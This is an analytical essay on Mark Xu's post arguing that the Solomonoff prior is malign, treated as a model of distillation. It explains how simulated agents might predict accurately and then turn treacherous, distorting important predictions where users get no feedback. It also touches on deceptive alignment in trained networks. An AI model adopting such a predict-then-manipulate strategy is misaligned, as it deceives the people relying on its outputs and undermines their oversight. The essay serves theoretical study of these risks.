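# Mark Xu's "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" as a model of distillation

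## The post, its sources and the ideas needed to follow it

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is an essay by Mark Xu about an idealised method of prediction. Xu posted it on 14 October 2020 to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of how to make advanced AI systems safe, and to LessWrong, a larger, connected discussion site. The method, Solomonoff induction, bases its predictions on every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Xu explains an argument that this could go wrong because some of the short programs would simulate whole universes, where agents could evolve and might have reasons to manipulate the predictions. The argument came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had published it four years earlier. By 2020, anyone who wanted to understand it had to read a difficult blog post, a clarification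 of that post, a set of objections and the comment threads underneath.

A copy of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* on what appears to be Xu's own blog gives its length as 5,098 words, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists a reading time of 16 minutes. Xu wrote near the top of the essay, "Very little of this content is original," and described his own part as fleshing out arguments and constructing examples.

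Xu was writing other explanatory posts around this time. Evan Hubinger's résumé names him as one of three people whom Hubinger mentored while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, a post Hubinger took up in November 2019. Hubinger credits that mentoring with Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, which explains the worry that a neural network might behave well in training only in order to get through it. Xu put the same disclaimer about originality at the top of that post, word for word, so it probably reflects how he saw this kind of writing in general more than any special modesty about the Solomonoff argument. (By December 2021 he and Christiano were the two research staff of the Alignment Research Center.)

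### Distillation and research debt

Two readers who later reviewed Xu's post for LessWrong called it a distillation, though Xu does not call it that. The Alignment Forum's entry on distillation, last edited two months before Xu posted, defines it as "taking a complex subject, and making it easier to understand". Machine-learning researchers use the word in an unrelated sense, for training one model (usually a small one) to imitate the outputs of another.

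The forum's entry takes its rationale from *Research Debt* (2017), an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online journal Distill. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the later trouble they create by writing software quickly. Olah and Carter think researchers create a similar debt whenever they publish a half-explained idea and move on, because every reader then has to work out the rest alone.

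Part of their argument concerns how the effort of keeping up grows with the size of a field. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another, each person spends some effort *a* on explaining their own work and some effort *b* on understanding each colleague's, for a total of roughly *a* + *bN*. As the field grows, *a* stays the same but *bN* rises, until people give up on following everyone and specialise more narrowly. Putting more effort into explaining lowers *b*, and the total saving grows with the number of readers. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

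Olah and Carter think the debt consists of more than bad prose. Often nobody has properly digested the idea, or the people who have never published their digested version. A distiller may then have to change the idea itself, with better abstractions, notation or pictures, and Olah and Carter say this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They also complain that the research community does not treat such work as "a real research contribution". They base these claims on their experience, and the readership figure is the only measurement they give.

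On this account, a distillation does not have to be shorter than what it explains. Xu's post takes more than twice as long to read as the earlier clarification.

### The Solomonoff prior

A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before looking at the evidence. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, gives a probability to every finite string of symbols. Strings of 0s and 1s are enough to show how it works.

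Fix a computer, and consider every program that could run on it without further input. A program L bits long receives the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight: a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program 1/2,048. One way to picture this is to imagine someone writing programs by tossing a fair coin, since 2^(−L) is exactly the chance that L tosses spell out one particular program. The probability of a string x is then the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it:

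P(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summing over every program p that prints x.

Xu's definition simplifies the usual technical version slightly. In that version, the sum runs over programs whose output *begins* with x, and no complete program may be the beginning of another. Without a restriction like the second, the weights could not serve as probabilities. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2^L programs of length L would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Xu's argument does not depend on these details.

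To predict with the prior, one conditions it on the data so far, and this is Solomonoff induction. In Xu's example someone has seen 0101 and wants the next bit. They look up the probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and rescale them so that they sum to one:

P(next bit is 0) = P(01010) / (P(01010) + P(01011)).

Suppose that only three programs fit 0101, with lengths invented for this example. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other two are each 8 bits long, and after 0101 one prints only 0s and the other only 1s. The weights of the three programs are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/256, or 8 to 1 to 1. The repeating program and the one that prints 0s both continue with 0, so the next bit is 0 with probability 9/10. If it is 0, the program that prints 1s no longer fits and is ruled out. For the bit after that, the repeating program prints 1 and the other remaining program prints 0, so the odds are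 8 to 1 in favour of 1.

So conditioning removes every program whose output has been wrong at any point and divides the probability among the remaining programs according to their length. A program's internal workings and running time don't affect its share, and a very short program may run for an astronomically long time.

People care about this procedure because it comes with a guarantee. If some program of L bits generates the data, the prior always gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−L), because that program alone contributes that much. The predictor's surprise at each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. The total surprise then cannot exceed L bits, however long the sequence is. For a world that a 1,000-bit program could produce, the limit is 1,000 bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* therefore presents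 the method as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) starts with two well-known difficulties: the prior depends on a choice of computer, and nobody can compute it.

The prior depends on a choice of computer because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In theory, this computer is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a minimal mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can imitate any other given a description of it. For most purposes, choosing the machine can be thought of as choosing a programming language. An interpreter for any such language can be written in any other, so moving between two languages lengthens a program by at most the length of the interpreter, say c bits. This reduces the program's weight by a factor of at most 2^c, and the bound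 is the same for all programs. Neth notes that the different Solomonoff priors converge as the amount of data grows.

But 2^c can be enormous. One of Xu's examples shows this, though he uses it for another purpose. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule, and programmers competing to write the shortest code for it have got it down to 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of 2^720, a number with 217 digits. It is therefore more accurate to speak of a family of Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine. Xu's argument uses the differences among them, because simulated agents could concentrate on users whose prior happens to favour the agents' own universe.

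Computing the prior P(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish, and the same obstacle arises here. We could run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it printed x. The total would rise towards P(x), but we would never know how much was still missing.

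### Where the argument was before October 2020

Christiano published *What does the universal prior actually look like?* on his blog in 2016. He asked readers to suppose that somebody builds a camera for an AI, conditions the universal prior on the bits from the camera, and uses the predictions to make economically important decisions. He warned that the result would be "really weird".

Christiano's post moves fast, even at the step on which most of its quantitative argument depends. He writes p for the prior itself and q for the distribution of sequences that anyone in the multiverse feeds into a system that uses p to make an important decision. He remarks in a bracket that "the whole thing is kind of complicated", and concludes within a few lines that no other distribution can predict better than q on average. The step is sound enough, but a newcomer has to work out alone why anyone would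 average over the multiverse and what the simulated agents gain by it.

People close to Christiano evidently absorbed the idea quickly. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post online by December 2017 that grew out of conversations with him and others, begins with the statement "The universal prior is malign" and then discusses causes and possible remedies.

In June 2018 a LessWrong user called X4vier posted *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*, which has 23 comments. Some of the argument's substance came out only in that discussion, not in the 2016 post. For instance, X4vier doubted that simulated agents would find the scheme worth the computation, since they would have to simulate many other universes to find out where anyone was using the prior. Christiano answered that their job was easy enough, but he agreed that the question was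 "a little bit complicated and not argued for in the post".

A month later, on 11 July 2018, Vlad Mikulik published *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior*. In this debate, a "consequentialist" is any agent that has preferences and acts on them. Mikulik wrote that Christiano's post had confused him for a long time. He blamed much of this on its framing, and had gathered from discussions that other people were confused in similar ways. He restated the argument as a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is easier to specify than the program one would naturally have in mind. The conclusion is that the reasoner's program therefore dominates the string's probability. Mikulik thought the effect was plausibly real but, unlike Christiano, did not think that such agents quite dominate the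 prior.

Some readers still had questions after reading the post. In the comments, one said it had not been obvious to them that the simulated reasoners would have unlimited time to think, and others debated how many bits it takes to single out a string that matters to somebody. One participant concluded that "the entire game is in the constants".

Xu acknowledges three of these predecessors in his opening lines. He credits Christiano's post with bringing the argument to his attention. He then links to "this clarification", almost certainly Mikulik's, and to some "counter-arguments" that he found stimulating. The latter description fits X4vier's post, and Xu later discusses X4vier's worry about the amount of computation required as one of the objections.

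Mikulik's testimony is the best evidence that the argument needed explaining, because he gave it at the time and was well placed to follow the original. A year later he co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how trained models might come to pursue goals of their own. Christiano came to much the same view of his own writing. In 2021, replying to a critic who had gone through the 2016 post almost line by line, he called the post "pretty unclear" and said he thought most people "bounce off of it". He then retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that discovers that its physics might be a Turing machine with 22 states. He made these remarks with hindsight, months after Xu's version appeared, and they concern only the original post.

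Some of the confusion had causes other than the writing. The blogger nostalgebraist left an objection under Christiano's post in 2018. By August 2024 he had also read Xu's post, and he wrote in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that the argument "never made sense to me". He could not see how agents inside a computer program could reason about what people do with a prior that no program can compute, and he had not found the question addressed in Xu's post or in any of the other treatments.

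## The argument as the post sets it out

Xu begins the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with an invented programming language called python^10. Before running a program, python^10 edits the letters and digits outside quoted text. It reduces each run of ten identical characters to a single copy and deletes any letter or digit not repeated this way, then runs the result as ordinary Python. To use Python's print command, a programmer therefore has to type ten p's, ten r's and so on.

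A programmer can get around this with Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as a program, because python^10 leaves quoted text alone. Typing exec takes 40 letters, and after that the programmer can put a normal Python program in quotes. For a program that only prints "Hello, world!", this saves one character, 66 instead of 67. But writing directly in python^10 adds nine characters for every letter or digit outside quotes, while exec adds 44 characters once. A program with a thousand such letters would need 9,000 extra characters without exec and roughly 44 with it. Xu points out that even if Python had no exec, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for some other language in python^10 and then use that language.

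So the shortest program for a task may work by running a different system, and it then has that system's faults. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, its shortest programs would not benefit from it, because they would all use exec to run Python code. Xu thinks the Solomonoff prior has a similar weakness, since it favours short programs however they produce their output.

### Four ways to predict what someone types

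Suppose the user wants to predict what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, and output what the simulated person types. It could simulate the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and find the person there. Or it could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

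These programs differ enormously in how much computation they need, but only their length affects their weight. For example, repeating a step 2^10 times takes about twice as much work as repeating it 2^9 − 1 times, but the program may well be shorter because 2^10 is easier to write down. Likewise, the whole universe probably takes fewer bits to describe than the Earth does, because it started from simpler conditions. A program that simulates the universe then needs extra bits to locate one person in it, which is easier in a simulation built around that person. Xu thinks the shortest program might be one that simulates the universe and picks out the typing. He adds that picking out the typing is likely to be very complicated, so even this program would be long.

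This program is often called the intended program because it predicts the data in the way the user has in mind. If the other universe is simpler than ours, a program that runs that universe and finds the person in its inhabitants' simulation may be shorter than the intended program. Such a program would be indirect in the same way as exec, but it would run a world of beings who may have quite different values from ours. If they want us to act in a certain way, they have a reason to alter their simulation.

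To use invented numbers, suppose the intended program and the other universe's program have both predicted a million keystrokes correctly, and the other universe's program is 10 bits shorter. It then has 1,024 times the weight of the intended program. If the other universe's inhabitants now send a false keystroke, the predictor will give that keystroke a probability of over 99.9%, ignoring all other programs. The real keystroke will rule their program out for good, but by then the user may already have acted on the prediction.

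Xu sums up the argument in three claims: many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, these agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed. Most of the essay defends these claims.

### Why there would be agents, and how they would reach the output

Xu's argument that the agents exist starts from the claim that a universe with regular laws takes very few bits to specify. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a very simple rule but produces rich behaviour. Evolution is also a fairly simple mathematical regularity, so Xu expects it to occur in many universes and to produce consequentialists in some of them. He then appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same useful things, such as resources and power. If their universe is hospitable, the agents will gradually gain control of more of it.

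A program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for turning its universe into a string of symbols. In the Game of Life, the program might read one particular cell at regular intervals. It might also output whether a certain pattern is present in a certain region, or whether the number of cells is odd or even.

The agents could work out most of this from within their own universe. If they discover that their physics is simple, they will know that short programs simulate their universe, and therefore that their own behaviour contributes to the Solomonoff prior. They might gain resources in other universes where someone relies on the prior by influencing it. Xu gives an example, which he calls contrived, of a user deciding what program to write and run next. Agents who controlled the answer could get the user to write a program that shares their values, or one that contains the agents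 themselves, and so "break into" the user's universe.

If our physics is simple, we are in the same position. Xu says the prior contains a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. We could make this program print any sequence of 1s and 0s we liked by moving iron to and from the Moon.

That would waste effort, because the program is so complicated that it has hardly any weight. Sensible agents would look for the simplest channels through which someone might read their universe. An inhabitant of the Game of Life might reason that the cells alive at the start are simpler to specify than other cells, and that reporting a cell's state directly is simpler than reporting its opposite. The inhabitant would then try to control the regions near those first cells. Agents could also use many channels at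 once, concentrating on those that are easy to control or that they can use while giving up little of what they value. Since each extra bit halves a program's weight, the few simplest channels have most of the influence, and the agents might need to give up only very small regions of space.

### The anthropic update

The agents' influence depends on how well they predict. Xu takes the no free lunch theorem, a result about the limits of any general-purpose prediction method, to show that nothing predicts better than the Solomonoff prior across all possible distributions over strings. So the agents cannot predict well in every possible world.

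But they gain nothing from accurate predictions about a world without life, or one where nobody uses the prior, so they can predict badly there in exchange for predicting better elsewhere. Xu concludes that they should consider only universes that have resources and where someone uses the prior for important decisions.

The agents can further narrow down which users to influence, because each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior. There is no agreed way to choose the machine, so different civilisations might well choose differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice a big open question with no answer in sight. The agents' own universe takes very few bits to describe on some machines and a great many on others. Users of the second kind of machine give the agents almost no weight whatever the agents do, so the agents may as well ignore them.

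Suppose there are a billion possible users, each with different data. Agents trying to serve them all would have to divide their weight in the prior a billion ways. If they serve only the thousand whose machines favour the agents' universe, each of those users gets a million times as much weight. This gain is called the anthropic update, because the agents infer from the universe they find themselves in that anyone whose predictions depend on them probably has a prior that makes that universe simple.

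Xu is "not sure" what fraction of universes would use a suitable machine, but thinks between one in a million and one in a billion seems reasonable. The agents could then devote a million to a billion times as much predictive power to the universes they care about, which is worth about 20 to 30 bits of program length. He also supposes, conservatively, that 1 in 1,000 of the decisions people make with the prior is important, which gives another factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. The combined advantage is a factor of between a billion and a trillion.

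In their full strategy, the agents consider every decision that anyone bases on the prior. They weight each decision by how much influence it would give them and by how strongly that user's version of the prior favours their universe. They then send a string of symbols that will sway some of these decisions toward what they want. Xu thinks it quite likely that, for a given important decision and version of the prior, such agents control a "non-trivial fraction" of the prior.

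Xu adds that the argument is closer to an existence claim than a universal one. Most simulated civilisations may be too complicated to matter, or may have no interest in us. The conclusion requires just one that is interested and simple enough, and it only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict the data equally well.

### How many bytes a universe takes

Xu next estimates how much information it takes to specify a universe containing consequentialists. He uses the Game of Life as a plausible lower bound and adds up three parts.

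Xu starts with the rules, and because of the anthropic update he uses the shortest known program for them, which is 6 bytes long. A friend who wrote a 96-byte version told him that the 6-byte program contains closer to 4 bytes of information.

The program also needs a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop. The smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has 10 cells, and in a variant called HighLife, a 12-cell pattern copies itself. Xu says he is no expert, but he thinks a pattern inside an 8-by-8 square could be enough. Such a square has 64 cells, each on or off, so describing it takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes.

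Xu allows 2 bytes for the output channel. The instruction could be to read a certain cell at a fixed interval, using whatever large number of steps is easiest to specify. He suggests the busy beaver numbers, which measure the longest time a program of a given size can run before stopping. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, so a very short description can specify an immense one.

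The rules take 6 bytes, which brings the total to 16 bytes. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe of consequentialists.

He compares this with the data that the user has fed into the prior by the time of an important decision. That data must indicate that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, that the decision is important, and which universal machine they are using. To estimate how much information this takes, Xu narrows down the possibilities step by step. Many programs do not simulate universes, and many universes have no observers. Some observers never invent the Solomonoff prior. Those who do make many decisions, of which very few are important and fewer still involve the prior, let alone this particular version of it. He puts the total at a megabyte or more, but admits to "some cart-horse issues" in this reasoning.

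If that is right, every program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with consequentialists takes at most 1,000 of those bytes. According to Xu, this leaves nearly the whole million for details that make the universe's inhabitants more likely to want to influence this decision.

### Five objections and Xu's replies

Xu then gives five reasons why the argument might be wrong, with a reply to each.

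Agents may be unable to control the simplest channels. Most of our universe is too far away for us ever to affect, even at the speed of light, so we probably can't control most of the simple ways of reading symbols out of it. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule for reading a cell might start at the first step, long before any agents exist.

Xu replies with Christiano's observation that the intended program also needs a complicated rule, because to predict someone's typing it must start reading at one particular moment and place. Simple channels predict the data badly whoever uses them, so needing a complicated one is not a special disadvantage for the agents. Their universe and channel together need only be simpler than other programs that predict equally well. Xu also points out that large numbers can have short descriptions, so specifying a very late starting step need not take many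 more bits than specifying the first.

**Speedy channels.** A program might read a cell at every step of the Game of Life. Agents could perhaps simulate the Earth inside their world, but probably not fast enough to compute a new prediction for every step.

The agents could finish the simulation first, store the predictions and broadcast them later at full speed. This works only on a channel that starts late enough, so it relies on the point about large numbers. Xu concedes that some channels may be physically impossible to control, for instance because signals in our universe cannot travel faster than light. In that case, he says, the agents would use the simplest channel they can control.

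X4vier worries that the computational burden of the necessary simulations might outweigh what the agents gain from them. The prior doesn't penalize long running times, but the agents could use the same computing power for things they value directly.

Xu calls the effort needed to simulate other universes an empirical question and does not claim to have a decisive answer. The effort is roughly fixed, while the number of universes the agents might influence is large, so the gain may justify it. Some universes will also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find it easy to simulate simpler ones. He accepts that simulation would take more effort if a user's decisions depended on exact historical details, since the agents would then need to be very precise.

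**Malign implies complex.** A program that predicts correctly for the first N bits and then starts to deceive must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it needs an instruction to switch. The honest program should therefore always outweigh the deceptive one.

Xu thinks this mistakes where the deception comes from. The program specifies only a universe and an output channel. The universe's inhabitants work out for themselves that they should predict well until an important decision comes up and then use their influence. Their plan follows from the universe's laws, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

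**Cancelling influence.** If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, their preferences will differ, and on average as many should push one way as the other. They can foresee this, so they may not try.

Xu replies that the civilisations may not be evenly matched. Since a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, a single simple universe might have most of the influence over any given version of the prior. Civilisations with different values will also care about different decisions, so few may both live in a universe simple enough to matter and care about the same decision.

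Xu thinks that even a hundred equally powerful civilisations could share the influence. Each would act with a probability of 1% and so expect a hundredth of the resources, which may be worthwhile if the resources are vast. (If each decided independently, there would be a 37% chance that none of them acted, so expecting the full hundredth requires some coordination.) He expects them to keep to such an arrangement for the reasons behind functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way. Civilisations might also form alliances through acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between parties who cannot communicate but can predict what the others will do, though Xu warns that this "leads to much weirdness".

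### Could a different prior avoid the problem?

In an addendum that he labels highly experimental speculation, Xu considers two ways of changing the prior.

The speed prior penalises a program's running time as well as its length, by adding the logarithm of the time to the length. With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. Faster programs might therefore outweigh the consequentialists, who have to evolve, take control of their universe, understand its physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything useful. But a universe with very fast consequentialists might still outweigh those programs.

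Xu also describes Hubinger's argument that even a fast program can be malign. The source is probably Hubinger's post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists alongside Xu's. One fast way to classify items may be to search for a neural network that can do it, and then use that network. The prior penalises the combined time of the search and the network. Searching for an especially fast network might add more time than that network would save. The fastest program overall could then contain a network that does more computation than it needs, and that network could use the extra computation for malign ends.

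The other proposal is to randomise the prior, which the user could do by letting the choice of universal machine depend on very precise historical data. To find out which version of the prior the user will have, simulated agents would need to reproduce that history exactly, which would take a great deal of computation. If they cannot find out, no civilisation gets the anthropic update, and perhaps none will bother with the decision at all. Xu notes that this proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. He notes that it also assumes the civilisations cannot coordinate with one another, although acausal trade might allow them to.

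A third possibility in the addendum requires no new prior. If we decide that the Solomonoff prior is too dangerous to use, agents elsewhere may reason as we do and avoid it too. Then nobody would rely on the prior or have a reason to manipulate it. Xu thinks this fails if agents in some universes never notice the danger. Where computing power is extremely plentiful, people who discover the prior might immediately start making decisions with a close approximation to it.

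Elsewhere in the addendum he asks what happens when agents capture one universe and use it to influence others. He thinks the cumulative effect "might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing".

### Limits on the conclusion

Xu concludes that agents who make decisions with the Solomonoff prior are likely to be influenced by simulated consequentialists. But he allows that this "might not be relevant in the real world" because the prior is so difficult to compute.

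Xu then gives one reason for practical concern, which is that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. Training favours some patterns over others before the data has settled which is right, so a network has an implicit prior too. Christiano claims that this prior is also likely to generalise catastrophically, meaning that a network could do well on its training data and then go badly wrong on new cases. Xu states the claim in one sentence without arguing for it. He refers readers to Christiano's *Learning the prior* for a possible way to tackle the problem.

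## How the explanation was built, and where it misleads

Comparing *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with its sources shows much of how Xu worked. Christiano's 2016 post and Mikulik's 2018 restatement already contained most of the argument, so the differences in Xu's text are usually choices that another writer could copy and test.

### From the sources to the essay

Xu's first good choice was the subject. By 2020 some researchers were stating the conclusion as a known fact, while others, including Mikulik, had publicly said it confused them. A writer looking for a similar subject can search for both, note where people say they got stuck, and later use those notes to test the finished explanation. For example, a reader of Mikulik's post had worried that the program would need a huge number of bits to specify a starting time late enough for the agents to have thought everything through. Xu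 answers this by pointing out that very large numbers can have short descriptions.

Xu then defines the prior and immediately uses it to predict the bit after 0101, before saying what is wrong with it. Christiano opens his post by predicting a weird result and goes straight to his camera example. A critic who answered that post in 2021 began by supplying a formal description of the Turing machines involved. Mikulik defines the prior but sets prediction aside because his argument doesn't need it.

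A good definition lets a reader work out a small case and includes everything the later argument relies on. Xu's does the first well and the second less well. He defines programs that print strings, but his argument is about programs that run universes. One commenter asked whether the "output" of such a program would be the final state of the Game of Life or all its states in turn. Xu answered, "All of the above." The prior contains every computable universe with every computable output channel, and these combinations differ only in how many bits they take. Including that answer would have made the essay clearer.

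The python^10 analogy appears in neither predecessor. Python^10 stands for the user's universal machine, and Xu confirmed in the comments that the interpreter called by exec stands for a universe full of agents. The analogy fails in one respect, because Python has no goals. It therefore explains why the shortest program might take a detour, but not why the detour would lead to manipulation. One commenter found the python^10 passage clear but got lost immediately afterward, where the agents start to alter their simulation.

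Christiano had already guessed that Turing machines with two to four states could run universes rich enough for life. He also thought that the agents' share of the prior, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, might plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion. Xu instead builds an estimate from parts that readers can look up and dispute. At least one reader disputed a part after following the link to the 6-byte Game of Life and finding a program that seemed to be 32 bytes long.

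Another check is to convert a new estimate into the units of the old one. Xu's 16 bytes are 128 bits, which gives a weight of about 3 × 10^(−39), while Christiano's fractions correspond to 20 to 30 bits. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Christiano added up all the agents' programs and Xu described one. But a gap of about 100 bits needs explaining, and Xu doesn't mention it.

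Christiano handled difficulties as he came to them, and some of his answers to X4vier appeared only in a comment thread. Xu gives each objection a heading, a statement and a reply, so readers can easily see what he has considered and what is missing. A writer can show such a list to somebody who rejects the argument and ask whether it includes their reason. One later commenter found their reason missing from Xu's five objections. They wanted to know how many universes of agents there are among programs up to a given length, and how many people there are using the prior to make decisions.

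Xu keeps his more speculative ideas in the addendum. One is that agents who simply like predicting well might do better than other programs on unimportant decisions, and might want to make our universe more predictable. Another starts from Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the prior to construct the goals that will control the entire future. Xu expects simulated agents to care a great deal about that decision, so the resulting goals would probably be those of some simulated universe. The conclusion still follows if the addendum is deleted, but the main text contains some equally rough guesses, such as that 1 in 1,000 decisions are important.

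Finally, Xu credits his sources. He links to his three predecessors, thanks Beth Barnes and Thomas Kwa for discussion and comments, and names Christiano and Hubinger again beside particular arguments. But Mikulik and X4vier appear only as links, so anyone reading a printed copy would not learn who they were. A writer can avoid this by writing out names and titles.

### What Xu left out

In Christiano's post, the agents first predict accurately so that their program gains weight. Later, most of them distort a prediction to get something they want, giving up some of that weight. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn, an AI safety term for a system behaving well only until it can benefit from behaving badly. He expects a few of the agents to keep predicting honestly forever.

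Xu has no section on the treacherous turn. He mentions it only briefly, in his reply to the objection that malign programs must be more complex, where he gives the agents' strategy as "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence". The commenter who got lost after python^10 had read some of Christiano's posts and asked where the treacherous turn had gone. This reader could see how an agent might predict the user's data and how it might control the user, but not how it could do both. The agent predicts the data first and exerts control later. Leaving this out also makes it harder to see what the agents lose by making a false prediction.

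Xu also shortened the discussion of motive. Christiano has a section on what agents could do if they controlled the prior, while Xu mostly relies on a sentence about gaining resources and an example he calls contrived. Another commenter didn't care about other universes, and so couldn't see why the agents would care about ours. Xu replied that he would like other universes to be full of people living happy lives. This is a low priority for him, but he expects beings who control most of their universe to eventually act on most of their priorities.

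The most serious omission is Christiano's section on competing programs. Part of the agents' advantage comes from working out who uses the prior and for what. In principle, a program could do this directly, without containing any agents who might act against the user. Christiano replies that such a program would have to contain a description of the prior, which he thinks would take far more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves. His critic in 2021 thought the agents would face much the same overhead, and the two still disagreed after a long exchange. Xu says only that the agents' universe must be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well, and he doesn't make that comparison when he gives numbers.

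### The megabyte and the missing rival

Xu compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed for a universe of agents with the megabyte of data the user has fed into the prior. A commenter objected that the agents are competing with the intended program, not the data. In an orderly universe, that program is shorter than the data, which is the reason for using Solomonoff induction.

The commenter concluded that the agents' advantages must be large enough to offset the complexity of their own universe. Xu states some of his figures as factors and others as bytes, so it is hard to judge whether the advantages are large enough without converting them all to bits.

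| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from serving only users with a suitable machine | a million to a billion times | 20 to 30 |
| Gain from serving only important decisions | 1,000 times | 10 |
| Cost of the Game of Life example | 16 bytes | 128 |
| Cost of a universe of agents, full range | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| The user's data | 1 megabyte | about 8 million |

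The gains come to 30 or 40 bits. Set against 128, they leave the agents at least 88 bits short, which is a factor of more than 10^26. (The commenter wrote "10-1000 bits" where Xu had bytes, and so understated the problem eightfold.)

Xu replied that he had meant the complexity of the data, so that the shortest program that prints it is a megabyte long. In the essay he had written "raw information", which is different, since a very short program can print a megabyte of the digits of pi. If we accept his correction, the intended program and the agents' program must both be at least a megabyte long, and we still don't know which is shorter.

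He also said it made little sense to him to think of the agents as competing with a "true" explanation, which he compared to making the exec version of "Hello, world!" compete with the version that uses print directly. But those two versions do compete, and Xu's example works only because the exec version is shorter.

Christiano had a better answer, which he gave in two other discussions. Under Mikulik's post in 2018 a reader argued that a program containing agents needs all the information in the intended program, plus extra for the agents. Christiano replied that the intended program also has to specify a universe that can support life, so this cost falls on both sides. It is therefore also wrong to charge the agents for all 128 bits. Leaving aside how likely they are to try, the agents come out ahead if

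agents' universe + a channel they can control + choice of target < our universe + location of the user's data,

with every term in bits. The choice of target appears because the agents have to divide their weight among everyone they want to influence. In 2021 Christiano put this cost at the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence. The 30 or 40 bits in the table belong here. They measure how far the agents can shorten their list of targets, and they don't directly offset the cost of a universe.

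The result may then depend mainly on the channels. In an example Christiano gave in 2021, with invented numbers, a fraction 2^(−1000) of all the ways to read a universe pick out one camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) pick out the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The agents' channel then takes 400 fewer bits to specify, enough to offset the length of Xu's 16-byte universe three times over. Christiano expects a gap in this direction because whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make it easy for a program to find, whereas the agents would choose their signals for that purpose and could send many at once.

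Description lengths of hundreds of bits are not absurd. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe by its position alone takes about 268 bits, though there might be a shorter description. But nobody has measured how many bits either channel takes to specify, how many predictions agents would want to influence, or what proportion of civilisations would try. A commenter under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) guessed that the argument would fail at some obstacle if someone tried to formalise it. The argument is plausible, but Xu's megabyte figure makes it look more settled than it is.

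### Wentworth on what enough data can do

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy each reviewed Xu's essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, in which the site's users looked back at that year's posts. Wentworth criticised the passage where Xu moves from the no free lunch theorem to agents who give up accuracy in worlds they don't care about.

Wentworth points out that Solomonoff induction has a much stronger guarantee than that theorem provides. With enough data, it predicts at least as well as any computable method in any computable world. Agents who manipulate the predictions in some world must therefore lose their influence there in the long run, however well they choose their targets.

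If the intended program is 1,000 bits long, the user's total surprise is limited to 1,000 bits. Each time the agents push the probability of the true next symbol down to 1 in 1,024, they add 10 bits of surprise. They can do this at most 100 times, even if the user makes predictions forever.

Wentworth concludes that enough data, supplied before anyone relies on the predictions, must remove the problem, though nobody can compute how much is enough. This guarantee covers only computable worlds, and Solomonoff induction is not computable, so the guarantee fails in a world that reacts to the inductor's own predictions. Someone could use a copy of the inductor to find out what it will predict and then make something else happen. Wentworth therefore thinks the method is malign in particular environments, not inherently. He expects the malignness to disappear once researchers have a good general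 way for a predictor to reason about a world that contains the predictor.

The guarantee also applies to the exact method, which nobody can run. Neth argues that computable approximations to it do not always converge as the data grows, so a version that somebody could build might not have the same guarantee.

Christiano replied that the agents need only some important decisions on which the user never gets feedback, and the ability to recognise them. They can then predict honestly everywhere else. This doesn't violate the limit on surprise, which counts only errors that the user's later data reveals. Even with feedback, a hundred false predictions might be enough if the first one led to a catastrophe. Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant for a user who got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes. He also thought it unlikely to matter much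 in realistic cases, because a predictor that runs hypotheses much cleverer than itself is making poor use of its computing power.

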